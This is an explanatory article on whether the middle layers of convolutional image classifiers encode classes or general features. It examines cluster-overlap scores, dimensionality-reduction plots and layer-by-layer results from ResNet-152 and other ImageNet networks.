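# Do the middle layers of convolutional image classifiers encode classes or general features? The evidence from overlapping class clusters

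## Convolutional classifiers, their activations, and the question

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "pomeranian" and "tennis ball". Each of its layers turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called the layer's activations. Only the last layer outputs class probabilities. Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, according to the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025). Since 2021, transformers, a different kind of network, have taken over.

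Researchers often study a trained classifier by feeding it labelled images and looking at where each layer places them. In the last layers, images of one class usually lie close together and apart from the other classes. In the middle layers, the classes often overlap. Many authors take this overlap as a sign that middle layers hold general features, useful for many classes and tasks, and that class-specific features appear only near the output. The overlap may not support that conclusion, partly because "class-specific" can refer to several properties of a layer.

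### From pixels to class probabilities

A colour image enters the network as a grid with three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Convolution slides a small filter over this grid. In a teaching example from Li and colleagues, the image measures 32 × 32 × 3 and the filter 5 × 5 × 3. At each position, the computer multiplies the filter's 75 weights by the 75 image values beneath them, then adds the products and a constant. The filter fits into 28 positions along each side (32 − 5 + 1), so the result is a 28 × 28 grid of numbers, called a feature map. A layer has many filters, and each filter's feature map is one channel of the layer's output. Six filters give a 28 × 28 × 6 block, and the next layer's filters extend through all six channels. Between convolutions, the network usually applies the rectified linear function, which replaces negative values with zero. Without a nonlinear step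 like this, a stack of convolutions would amount to a single linear operation.

Pooling shrinks a feature map by replacing each small window with one number, either its largest value (max pooling) or its mean (average pooling). In an example from *Pooling*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, a 2 × 2 window with the values 0, 1, 3 and 4 becomes 4 under max pooling and 2 under average pooling. Global average pooling takes the mean over the entire map, which leaves one number per channel and discards the position of the response. A convolution can also shrink the map if its filter moves two positions at a time (a stride of two).

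Each activation depends on a limited region of the image, its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width of this region for a chain of L layers:

r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1), summed over l = 1 to L

Here k_l is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer l, and s_l is its stride. The receptive field grows faster in deeper layers because the strides multiply, so one step across a shrunken map spans many pixels of the original image.

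ResNet-50, which He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2016), is an example of how these components are combined. It takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels. One convolution with 7 × 7 filters and one max pooling step reduce the grid to 56 × 56. Sixteen residual blocks follow, in four stages of three, four, six and three blocks. Each block contains three convolutions (1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 1 × 1), together called F, and a shortcut that carries the block's input x around them. The block outputs F(x) + x, so it can adjust its input without having to rebuild it. Stages 2, 3 and 4 each start by halving the grid's height and width, and each outputs twice as many channels as the stage before it.

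| Part of ResNet-50 | Output (height × width × channels) | Numbers in the output | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 1 |
| First convolution and max pooling | 56 × 56 × 64 | 200,704 | 11 |
| Stage 1 | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 | 35 |
| Stage 2 | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 | 99 |
| Stage 3 | 14 × 14 × 1024 | 200,704 | 291 |
| Stage 4 | 7 × 7 × 2048 | 100,352 | 483 |

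The middle layers are the convolutional layers between the first and last stages. In ResNet-50 these are stages 2 and 3, ten of the sixteen blocks. The receptive fields in the table follow from the formula above. An activation at the end of stage 1 depends on a patch of 35 × 35 pixels, too small for most objects in a photograph of this size. By the end of stage 3 the theoretical field is wider than the whole image. But Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the influence of pixels follows a Gaussian curve and that the effective field occupies only a fraction of the theoretical one. Many middle-layer activations therefore probably respond to something fairly local, such as an eye or a patch of fur.

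After stage 4, global average pooling leaves 2048 numbers. The final linear layer computes a score z for each class, which is a weighted sum of those 2048 numbers plus a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The loss for one training image is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class y. The loss is close to 0 when this probability is close to 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training changes the weights in every layer to lower the average loss, but the loss depends on the middle layers only through the output. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that the cross-entropy directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable. Any such separation in earlier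 layers is a by-product.

### Activation vectors and class clusters

A layer's response to an image is a block of numbers. To compare images, researchers turn this block into a list, called the activation vector, in one of two ways. A flattened vector contains the value of every channel at every position, while a pooled vector contains each channel's average over all positions. At the end of stage 3 of ResNet-50, the flattened vector has 200,704 numbers and the pooled vector has 1,024.

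The flattened and pooled vectors can give different pictures of the same layer. If a dog moves from the left of a photograph to the right, the flattened vector changes a great deal, because the responses move to other positions, while the pooled vector stays nearly the same. Averaging also weakens localized responses. A channel that responds strongly at only one position of a 14 × 14 map contributes just 1/196 of that response to the pooled vector. In practice, the flattened vector is often too large to use. A linear classifier for 1000 classes on the flattened output of stage 1 would need about 800 million weights, far more than ResNet-50 itself has. Alain and Bengio pooled each channel when they studied this network.

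An activation vector is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector. If fifty images from each of 1000 classes pass through the network, every layer produces 50,000 points, fifty per class. The points of one class form its class cluster, even if they are spread out and mixed with the points of many other classes. Clusters overlap to the degree that activation vectors of different classes are as close to each other as vectors of the same class.

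Most of the measurements use one of four data sets. The version of ImageNet used in the yearly recognition challenge has 1000 classes, with 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images, but in 100 classes grouped into 20 superclasses, such as flowers and trees. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels.

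These data sets differ in how mixed their classes are before any network processes them. On MNIST, a nearest-neighbour method that compares raw pixels misclassifies only 3 to 5% of the test digits (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*), so the pixels alone place most digits near others of their class. ImageNet's classes are much harder to separate by raw pixels, partly because 118 of the 1000 are dog breeds (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). A finding about overlap on MNIST may therefore reveal little about overlap on ImageNet.

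### Where the common reading comes from

In the usual account of a convolutional classifier, early layers respond to edges and textures, and late layers respond to objects. The best-known source for this account is *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). The paper's ImageNet classifier had five convolutional layers, then two fully connected layers (in which every output depends on every input) and a softmax layer.

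To find out what excites a channel, Zeiler and Fergus ran the validation images through the network and selected the channel's nine strongest activations. For each one, they set all other activations in the layer to zero and worked backwards to the pixels, returning each value to the position where max pooling had found it, setting negative values to zero and applying the same filters in transposed form. The resulting pattern shows which structures in the image produced the activation. To check the method, they covered parts of an image with a grey square. The channel's activity dropped strongly when the square hid the structure shown in the visualization.

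The channels in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Those in layer 3 responded to text and to textures such as mesh. Layer 4, described as "more class-specific", had channels for dog faces and birds' legs. The channels in layer 5 responded to entire objects in varying poses, including keyboards and dogs.

These pictures are weaker evidence than their reputation suggests for general features in the middle layers and class-specific ones at the end. They show class-related channels in layer 4 of five, which is a middle layer. A channel for dog faces is also not specific to any one class if more than a hundred classes are dogs. One channel in layer 5 responded to background grass rather than an object, in photographs that otherwise had little in common. The pictures also show only each channel's nine strongest responses, so we can't learn from them how it responds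 more weakly to thousands of other images.

Later work raised doubts about the method. The review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls subjectivity a major limitation of visualization, because researchers typically interpret the pictures from their own methods. The technique also depends on the architecture. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), it gave no clear images for the higher layers of a network without max pooling.

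The picture of mixed and separate clouds has a different early source, *DeCAF* (2013). Donahue, Jia and colleagues trained a similar network on ImageNet and plotted the activation vectors of validation images with t-SNE, an algorithm that arranges high-dimensional points on a plane and tries to keep near neighbours together. They coloured the points by broad category, not by the 1000 classes. The categories came from upper levels of WordNet, the word hierarchy that ImageNet's creators followed when they built the data set, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). The points showed no clustering by category in the first pooling layer but clustered clearly in the sixth layer, the first fully connected one. Donahue and colleagues found this compatible with the "common deep learning knowledge" that early layers learn low-level features and later layers high-level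 ones. But they did not plot the layers in between, and their recognition experiments skipped all layers before the fifth because they thought earlier convolutional layers were unlikely to contain a richer semantic representation.

In 2016 Alain and Bengio wrote that there were "good arguments" that the first layers hold relatively general filters, which would work on an entirely different set of images, and that the last layers are specific to their data set. *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation* (2021) treats as plausible a similar assumption, that early layers are dominated by the input and late layers are more related to the class. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) applies this account to clusters. It says that images of different classes cluster together in early layers, because those layers capture features the classes share, and form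 distinct clusters in deeper layers, because those contain more class-specific information. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) still uses the older, visual form of the account. It describes a progression from edges to abstract patterns in a classifier for eye scans, after inspecting sixteen channels in each of eight layers.

### Four meanings of "class-specific"

These authors do not all have the same property in mind. Zeiler and Fergus were describing what excites single channels, Donahue and colleagues where images lie in relation to each other, and Alain and Bengio whether filters would work on other data. At least four meanings are in circulation:

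- Separate clusters: activation vectors of the same class lie closer to each other than to the vectors of other classes.
- Decodable labels: a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that learns from the layer's frozen activations, predicts the classes of new images accurately.
- Class-selective channels: single channels respond much more strongly to one class than to the others.
- Features useless for other tasks: what the layer computes helps with the classes the network trained on, and hardly at all with different images or classes.

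Papers use the same vocabulary for quite different procedures. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) trains linear classifiers on successive frozen layers to find where a network "starts to be task specific". This tests decodability. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) instead scores how well each filter's response, on its own, picks out the objects of a class.

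The argument from mixed clouds to general features infers usefulness for other tasks from the position of clusters. That inference needs a premise, usually that classes mix because they share features, and that shared features are the ones other tasks can use. Donahue and colleagues reasoned in nearly the opposite direction. They found that their network's sixth-layer vectors for photographs from SUN-397, a collection of scenes on which it had not trained, clustered well by categories such as indoor and outdoor. Because of this clustering, they considered the features an excellent starting point for recognizing classes the network had never seen.

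## How the overlap of class clusters is measured

Donahue and colleagues used a t-SNE plot to judge by eye whether their activation vectors clustered. Many later studies compute a score directly from the vectors. Much of the evidence about middle layers comes from four such scores: neighbourhood purity, the adjusted Rand index, the generalized discrimination value and separation fuzziness. These scores can give conflicting results for the same layer because each defines overlap differently.

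### Neighbourhood purity

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, took each image in a layer, found the k images with the closest activation vectors and counted how many of them belonged to the same class. Neighbourhood purity is the average share:

purity = (1/N) Σ_i (m_i / k)

Here N is the number of images, and m_i is the number of image i's k nearest neighbours that share its class. If 3 of an image's 30 neighbours are classmates, the image contributes 0.1. (Doimo and colleagues call this score the overlap with the ground truth. The name is confusing, since a high value means that the classes overlap little.)

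They used 90,000 ImageNet images, 300 from each of 300 classes, and set k to 30. The results changed little with other values of k or with fewer images. The sharp rise in the last layers became hard to see only at k = 300. Each image shares its class with only 299 others in this sample, so k = 300 requires the entire class to lie closer than any other image.

Purity depends only on the order of the distances. Two classes score 1 whether the gap between them is narrow or wide, as long as each image's nearest neighbours belong to its class. A class also doesn't have to form a single cluster to be pure. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, plotted the layers of a ResNet-50 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. In the earlier layers, the class "bag" formed two widely separated clusters,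 one of purses with clear handles and one of clutches and satchels, and both would count as pure.

In high-dimensional layers, a few images can become neighbours of almost all the others. Doimo and colleagues found that a single image appeared in 75,663 of the 90,000 neighbourhoods in layer 34 of a ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50. Most of these "hubs" showed simple patterns, such as a blob on a plain background. Only 299 other images share a hub's class, so nearly all of its appearances lower the purity. Low purity can therefore partly reflect hubs. The soft nearest neighbour loss, a related score, replaces the cut-off at k with weights that decrease with distance.

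### The adjusted Rand index

Another approach is to look for clusters without using the labels and then check whether they match the classes. Doimo and colleagues searched for peaks in the density of the activation vectors. They estimated the density around each image from the distance to its 30th nearest neighbour. An image with a higher density than all its neighbours became the peak of a cluster, unless it was a neighbour of a denser image. They assigned every other image to the cluster of the nearest image with a higher density. Finally, they merged two peaks if the dip in density between them was small enough to be a chance fluctuation.

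The Rand index compares the resulting clusters with the classes, one pair of images at a time. Let a be the number of pairs that are together in both groupings, b the number that are apart in both, and M the number of all pairs. The Rand index is (a + b)/M. With many classes, this number is high even for useless clusters, because most pairs are apart in any grouping. If a computer assigns images from 300 equal classes to 300 clusters at random, the index is about 0.993. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the agreement n_c that chance would produce:

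ARI = (a + b − n_c) / (M − n_c)

It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random clusters.

The ARI is stricter than purity because a perfect score requires each cluster to contain one class and each class to fall into one cluster. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), which extends this work to other networks, reports a purity of 0.37 but an ARI of only 0.05 at the output of AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier. The neighbourhoods were fairly pure, but the clusters contained mixtures of classes.

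The ARI also depends on the clustering algorithm. The algorithm found 49 peaks in the raw pixels when it chose the number of neighbours separately for each image, but only four when it used 30 neighbours for every image. In VGG-19, another convolutional network, the ARI for two broad groups, animals and objects, dropped sharply at a max pooling step. The step had moved the groups' two peaks closer together, and the algorithm merged them even though the groups had not mixed. An ARI near 0 therefore means that the algorithm found no clusters resembling the classes, not that the classes are thoroughly mixed.

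### The generalized discrimination value

Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, introduced a score that needs neither a number of neighbours nor a clustering algorithm. They first standardise each dimension of the activation vectors: they subtract its mean and divide by twice its standard deviation. Then they compare average distances:

GDV = (1/√d) · (mean distance within classes − mean distance between classes)

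Here d is the number of dimensions. The first mean is over classes, and the second is over pairs of classes. The value is 0 if the labels are unrelated to the positions, and it becomes more negative as the classes separate.

The GDV was tested on points drawn from two round Gaussian clouds in the plane, centred at (0, 0) and (1, 1). With a standard deviation of 0.2, the clouds were clearly separate and the GDV was −0.72. On the normalised scale, the mean distance works out at about 0.23 within a cloud and 0.95 between the clouds. With a standard deviation of 1, the clouds overlapped heavily and the GDV was −0.14.

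Schilling and colleagues give −1 as the value for perfect separation and consider the score comparable across tasks with different numbers of classes. But the formula implies that the lowest possible score depends on the number of classes, because standardising fixes the total variance and so limits how far apart the classes can be. For K classes of equal size, the GDV cannot fall below −√(K / (2(K − 1))), which is −1 for two classes, about −0.75 for ten and −0.71 for 1000.

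Their main experiments used multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of fully connected layers. These had 15 hidden layers, either all with 256 units or narrowing from 256 to 116. Schilling and colleagues computed the GDV of the test images in every layer:

| Data set | GDV of the raw pixels | Layers before the rapid fall | GDV at the end of the rapid fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | not stated | 0 | about −0.4 |
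| Fashion-MNIST | about −0.15 | 2 | about −0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | about −0.03 | 5 | about −0.1 |

On MNIST, the value fell from the first layer onward. On CIFAR-10, it stayed flat or rose for about five layers before falling. The rapid fall lasted about five layers on all three data sets. Schilling and colleagues suggest that complex images require preparatory steps that temporarily merge classes. They also trained perceptrons with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers on CIFAR-10, and the value followed the same curve in each, up to its last layer. In every layer, the classes separated better for the training images than for the test images.

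None of these curves comes from a convolutional network. A perceptron has to learn to recognize a pattern separately at each position, so its slow start on CIFAR-10 may not occur in convolutional networks, which apply the same filter at every position.

Schilling and colleagues did measure the GDV in convolutional networks. In a 15-layer network without pooling, trained on MNIST, it had an initial phase, a rapid fall and a final phase. They also took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and gave it photographs from Caltech-101, which has different classes. The GDV had no phase of rapid decline across the network's 175 layers (by their count). It dropped sharply only in the second-last layer and rose again in the softmax output. They did not find this surprising, since the photographs were complex and the classes were new to the network. But without a curve for ImageNet's own classes, we can't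 tell how much each reason contributed.

They also applied the GDV to deep belief networks, which are not convolutional either and learn without labels. On MNIST, the GDV fell for about 30 layers, so class clusters can tighten without training on class labels.

Later work supports the score's reliability. *Quantifying the separability of data classes in neural networks* (Schilling, Maier and colleagues, 2021) reports that each layer ends training with nearly the same GDV whatever the network's initial weights. *Hidden Classification Layers* (2023) used the GDV to test whether adding classification layers inside ResNets improves class separation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

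However, the GDV also depends on the coordinates in which a layer represents information. In the 2019 study, Schilling and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial data sets with an average GDV of −0.115 and multiplied each by a random square matrix, which changed the GDV by up to about 0.1 in either direction. Such a matrix is almost always invertible, so the multiplication loses no information about the classes, and a linear classifier could separate them just as well as before.

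### Separation fuzziness

He and Su (2023), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, compare the scatter of images around their class means with the scatter of the class means themselves. For n images in K classes, with n_k images in class k, they define two matrices:

SSb = (1/n) Σ_k n_k (x̄_k − x̄)(x̄_k − x̄)ᵀ

SSw = (1/n) Σ_k Σ_i (x_ki − x̄_k)(x_ki − x̄_k)ᵀ

Here x_ki is the activation vector of image i in class k, x̄_k is the mean of class k, and x̄ is the mean of all images. SSb describes the scatter between classes and SSw the scatter within them. Separation fuzziness is

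D = Tr(SSw SSb⁺)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and SSb⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of SSb. The pseudo-inverse is necessary because SSb has no ordinary inverse if there are more dimensions than class means can fill.

The formula is easier to read after splitting SSb into its principal axes. Let u_j be an axis along which the class means vary, and λ_j their variance along it. Then

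D = Σ_j (u_jᵀ SSw u_j) / λ_j

Each term is the variance within classes divided by the variance between classes, both along the same axis. The means of K classes span at most K − 1 axes, so the two clouds of Schilling and colleagues have only one, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The means have a variance of 0.5 along this line, so D is 0.04/0.5 = 0.08 when the clouds are separated and 1/0.5 = 2 when they overlap. If every class shrinks to a point, D is 0.

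Purity and the GDV are both based on distances, and a squared distance is the sum of the squared differences along all perpendicular directions, so every direction counts. In purity, directions along which the activations vary more have more influence, whereas the GDV standardises each dimension to the same spread. In both scores, differences in background, lighting or position push two images of one class apart just as much as a difference in class would. Separation fuzziness, D, counts variation only in the directions in which the class means differ. With ten classes, there are at most nine such directions, out of 200,704 in the flattened output of ResNet-50's stage 3. A class difference confined to a few directions can therefore leave purity near chance and the GDV near 0 while D is small.

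Because D depends on class means, two classes with nearly the same mean can produce a very large term even if all other classes are well separated. D also doesn't measure how well a linear classifier would do, since such a classifier can use directions outside the class means to cancel noise. The same caution applies to scores that divide by the total spread. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) uses one such score to study language models and points out that two layers with equal scores can still differ in how separable the classes are.

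### What two-dimensional pictures do to overlap

Plotting a layer requires reducing thousands of dimensions to two. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them, and projects the data orthogonally onto the first two. This projection keeps the most variance of any linear map to two dimensions, as de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) explain in their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*.

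A PCA plot is a projection, which drops some of the squared differences that make up the distance between two points, so points can appear closer together than they are but never farther apart. A gap between two classes in the plot therefore means there is a gap at least as wide in the full space, but classes that overlap in the plot may still be far apart along a direction it leaves out. This is likely when there are many classes, because ten class means at equal distances from each other span nine dimensions, more than a plot can show.

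Hoyt and Owen show that how much classes appear to overlap depends heavily on the choice of axes. They plotted the activation vectors of planes, cars, ships and trucks from a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The four classes overlapped heavily when the axes were computed from all ten classes, but the same vectors formed distinct elongated clouds in the later layers when the axes were computed from these four classes alone. In an eight-layer fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, He and Su similarly found that PCA plots of the middle layers showed no clear pattern, although D fell steadily from layer to layer.

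t-SNE works differently and can distort distances both ways. It first converts the distances d_ij from image i into probabilities that describe how likely each other image is to be its neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_m exp(−d_im² / 2σ_i²), summed over all m other than i

The user sets the perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm sets σ_i to match. It then moves the points on the plane until their neighbour probabilities resemble those in the data.

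Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that such a plot does not reveal how strongly the data cluster. Suppose we add the same constant C to every squared distance. The factor exp(−C / 2σ_i²) then appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and it cancels. The plot stays the same, yet a large C makes all distances nearly equal. Bergam and colleagues constructed such an "impostor" for a data set of 2,638 cells. It had much weaker clusters than the original, but its t-SNE plot was practically indistinguishable. (Neighbourhood purity would not reveal the difference either, because the order of the distances is unchanged.)

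t-SNE can also hide clusters that exist in the data. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two high-dimensional Gaussian clouds, which t-SNE displayed as two clusters. After they added a single point at the centre of the data, the two clusters disappeared from the plot. They also found that changing the distances between 200 equally spaced points by about 1% produced strikingly different plots.

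Results vary with the random seed, too. Hoyt and Owen used the same seed for every layer because the position of a well-separated cluster in the plot can depend on it. UMAP, another popular method, also tries to preserve neighbours rather than distances. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) proves lower bounds on the number of dimensions such methods need and concludes that plots in two or three dimensions must misrepresent part of the neighbourhood structure. In the debate over whether to abandon these plots, de Bodt and colleagues defend them as a source of hypotheses that researchers should then test in other ways. A suitable test for overlap is a score computed on the full activation vectors.

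### Baselines from shuffled labels

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what it would be if the labels and activations were unrelated. Researchers can find this baseline by shuffling the labels among the images, keeping the activation vectors the same, and computing the score again.

| Score | Shuffled labels | Every class shrunk to its own point |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood purity | about 0.1 for ten equal classes, 0.003 for 300 | 1 |
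| ARI | about 0 | 1 |
| GDV | about 0 | −1 for two equal classes, at best −0.75 for ten |
| Separation fuzziness | no fixed value | 0 |

A purity of 0.1 is therefore no better than chance with ten classes, but thirty times chance with 300.

Separation fuzziness can be misleadingly low when there are few images and many dimensions. For two classes of 50 random vectors each, with 200,704 independent dimensions of equal variance, D is about 2 × 50/200,704, or 0.0005. This looks like near-perfect separation even though the labels are arbitrary. Small chance differences between the two means add up over all the dimensions, so the distance between the means becomes much larger than the scatter along the line joining them. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the effect is weaker, and shuffling the labels shows how much weaker.

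A baseline is also important when researchers use the class labels to choose a clustering setting. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) groups activation vectors within a certain distance of each other and chooses the distance at which the clusters best match the classes. The score for this match is 0.7 times the share of images that belong to the majority class of their cluster, plus 0.3 times the share that are in the main cluster of their class. The paper uses 200 CIFAR-10 images, 20 per class. If the distance is so small that every image is its own cluster, the first share is 1 and the second is 10/200 (one image per class), so the score is 0.715 even with shuffled labels.

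Shuffling shows whether a layer separates the classes at all, but some of that separation may already be present in the images. For MNIST, Doimo and colleagues measured a purity of about 0.78 in the raw pixels. The input's score is therefore a second baseline, and only a layer's difference from it can come from the network.

### Flattened and pooled vectors

Apart from a change of scale, average pooling is itself a projection that drops each channel's variation across positions. If this variation has little to do with class, pooling removes noise and the classes become easier to tell apart. But if the classes differ mainly in where a channel responds, pooling makes them overlap more.

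ResNet-152 allows a direct comparison of flattened and pooled vectors, because its last average pooling step converts the first into the second without learned weights. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* reports that 31% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours remained the same after this step. Doimo and colleagues reported 61% in 2020. Both figures mean that averaging alone replaced a large share of the neighbours.

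Pooling may also explain the sharp drop near the end of the GDV curve for ResNet-50. Schilling and colleagues attribute the drop to a fully connected layer that combines features from different positions, but the standard ResNet-50 applies global average pooling just before its final layer, which also combines positions.

Some studies use different vectors for different measurements. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* computed purity and the ARI for ResNet-152 from flattened vectors, but trained its linear probes on average-pooled ones. If a probe can separate classes in a layer where purity is low, part of the difference may come from the averaging.

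## Networks trained on ImageNet: class clusters form in the last layers

Doimo and colleagues used neighbourhood purity and the ARI to follow class clusters through a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. Their 90,000 images from 300 randomly chosen classes formed clusters that matched single classes only in about the last ten of the network's 153 layers. Two much broader groups, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of man-made objects, appeared about 45 layers earlier. Clusters form in a similar order in other convolutional networks, although how late the classes seem to separate depends partly on how researchers compare the activation vectors.

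### ResNet-152, layer by layer

ResNet-152 has the same four stages as ResNet-50, but with 3, 8, 36 and 3 blocks. If every convolution counts as a layer, the stages end at layers 10, 34, 142 and 151. Average pooling is layer 152 and the final linear layer is layer 153. The middle layers, stages 2 and 3, run from layer 11 to layer 142.

In the raw pixels, the images formed two large density peaks, one of mostly light images and one of mostly dark ones. This division is useless for classification, and it disappeared within the first 34 layers, leaving a single peak. At layer 97, after 21 of the 36 blocks in stage 3, there were again two large peaks, one of mostly animals and one of mostly artefacts. These still contained 97% of the images at layer 142. In stage 4 they broke up into many smaller peaks. Purity rose from 0.10 to 0.72 within about ten layers, and the ARI for the 300 classes rose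 from 0 to 0.55 by the output.

The doctoral thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, which Diego Doimo completed in 2022 and posted in October 2025, adds values for the individual blocks of stage 4:

| Layer | Position in the network | Density peaks | Purity | ARI for the 300 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pixels | Two large ones, light and dark images | near 0 | about 0 |
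| 34 | End of stage 2 | One | near 0 | about 0 |
| 97 | Inside stage 3 | Two large ones, mostly animals and mostly artefacts | near 0 | about 0 |
| 142 | End of stage 3 | The same two, with 97% of the images | 0.10 | about 0 |
| 145 | First block of stage 4 | Groups of similar classes | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 148 | Second block of stage 4 | Similar classes and some single classes | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 151 | End of stage 4 | Increasingly single classes | 0.7 | 0.4 |
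| 153 | Output | Roughly one per class | 0.83 | 0.55 to 0.6 |

Similar classes stayed together longest. At layer 145, one peak contained beach wagons, convertibles and minivans, and another contained three dog breeds (Samoyed, keeshond and chow). At layer 148, iPods, piggy banks and beer bottles each had their own peak, while other peaks still combined several kinds of bird or ship. Some of this order remained at the output. Doimo and colleagues merged the final peaks step by step, starting with those that had the highest density between them. The resulting tree separated mammals from other animals and placed similar dog breeds on neighbouring branches.

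Purity at layer 142 averaged 0.10 but varied widely between images. Most images had almost no images of their own class among their 30 nearest neighbours, while a minority had many. At layer 151, some images still had a purity near 0 while others had a purity near 1, so the classes did not all separate at the same depth. The average of 0.10 at layer 142 is also about thirty times the level expected by chance. By the end of the middle layers, the network had begun to bring images of the same class together, although no single-class clusters existed yet.

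Doimo and colleagues compare the change in stage 4 to nucleation, the sudden formation of droplets or crystals in a fluid. They base this partly on how fast an image's neighbours changed from layer to layer. Up to layer 142, consecutive layers shared about 95% of these neighbours, and replacing half of them took 20 to 30 layers. After layer 142, a single layer replaced 45%. But the network also halves the height and width of its grid at this point, and the neighbours changed noticeably at the earlier halving steps too, so part of the jump may come from the architecture.

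How abrupt the change seems also depends on whether we measure depth in layers or stages. Stage 4 contains only nine of the 151 convolutional layers, so the class clusters form within 6% of the network's depth. But stage 4 is one of four stages, and it is short because ResNet-152 has most of its blocks in stage 3. A reviewer of the paper by Doimo and colleagues complained that its graph gave the 108 layers from 34 to 142 the same width as the first ten. Even spacing would make the rise look steeper. The reviewer also suspected that the late change might simply result from the network learning more complex features.

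### Broad groups before single classes

The two large peaks in the middle layers each contained many animals and many artefacts. At layer 142, the ARI for the division into animals and artefacts was 0.22. For two equal groups and two equal clusters, the ARI is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images that fall in the cluster matching their group. An ARI of 0.22 then gives a p of about 0.73, so roughly a quarter of the images were in the wrong cluster. In the thesis's results for VGG-19, the separation was greatest at layer 15, where one peak had 29,480 images, 70% of them animals, and the other had 42,225, 57% of them objects.

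In stage 4 of ResNet-152, the ARI for animals and artefacts fell back to 0 because each group was now spread over many small clusters. The two groups had not mixed again. At the output, animal peaks still lay mostly on one side and artefact peaks on the other.

The middle layers can therefore be quite ordered despite their low purity. An image of a Samoyed has a purity of 0 for the 300 classes whether its 30 nearest neighbours are all keeshonds and chows or all trucks. The ARI for the 300 classes can't distinguish between these cases either, as long as each cluster contains many classes.

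Another comparison by Doimo and colleagues, using 5,000 images from 50 classes, supports this reading. They compared layers with the output using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same images. Linear CKA, which mostly reflects the large-scale arrangement, rose steadily from the early layers onward. Gaussian CKA, which gives weight only to images close to each other, rose late, and the rise was sharper the smaller the distance they allowed. The large-scale arrangement thus approaches its final form gradually, and the late, sudden change is in which images are close neighbours.

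The network may distinguish even the broad groups well before they form separate density peaks at layer 97 of ResNet-152. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) tested this by training linear classifiers on individual layers of ImageNet networks. Early layers distinguished the broadest groups almost as well as the output layer did, while closely related classes required deeper layers. A linear classifier doesn't need a gap in density between two groups, so it can tell animals from artefacts in layers where both belong to one peak.

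The same work found that some classes do not need the deepest layers. For "ping-pong ball" and "horizontal bar", intermediate layers of GoogLeNet, a deeper network than AlexNet, gave more accurate results than its output. These images consist of simple features, which is probably why further layers did not help. An average over 300 classes would not reveal such exceptions.

### Other networks

Doimo and colleagues repeated the purity measurement with ten other convolutional networks, including DenseNets, VGG networks and GoogLeNet. In all of them, purity stayed near 0 for many layers and rose sharply near the output. In deeper networks the rise was later and steeper, even when layer position was measured as a fraction of total depth.

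The thesis extends the search for density peaks to AlexNet, VGG-19 and a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and relates them to each other instead of sliding filters over them:

| Network | Where clusters for single classes form | Purity at the output | ARI at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Hardly at all, even in the fully connected layers | 0.37 | 0.05 |
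| VGG-19 | In the three fully connected layers | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-152 | In stage 4, the last convolutional stage | 0.83 | 0.55 to 0.6 |
| Vision transformer | Gradually, from about the middle of its 24 blocks | 0.75 | 0.55 |

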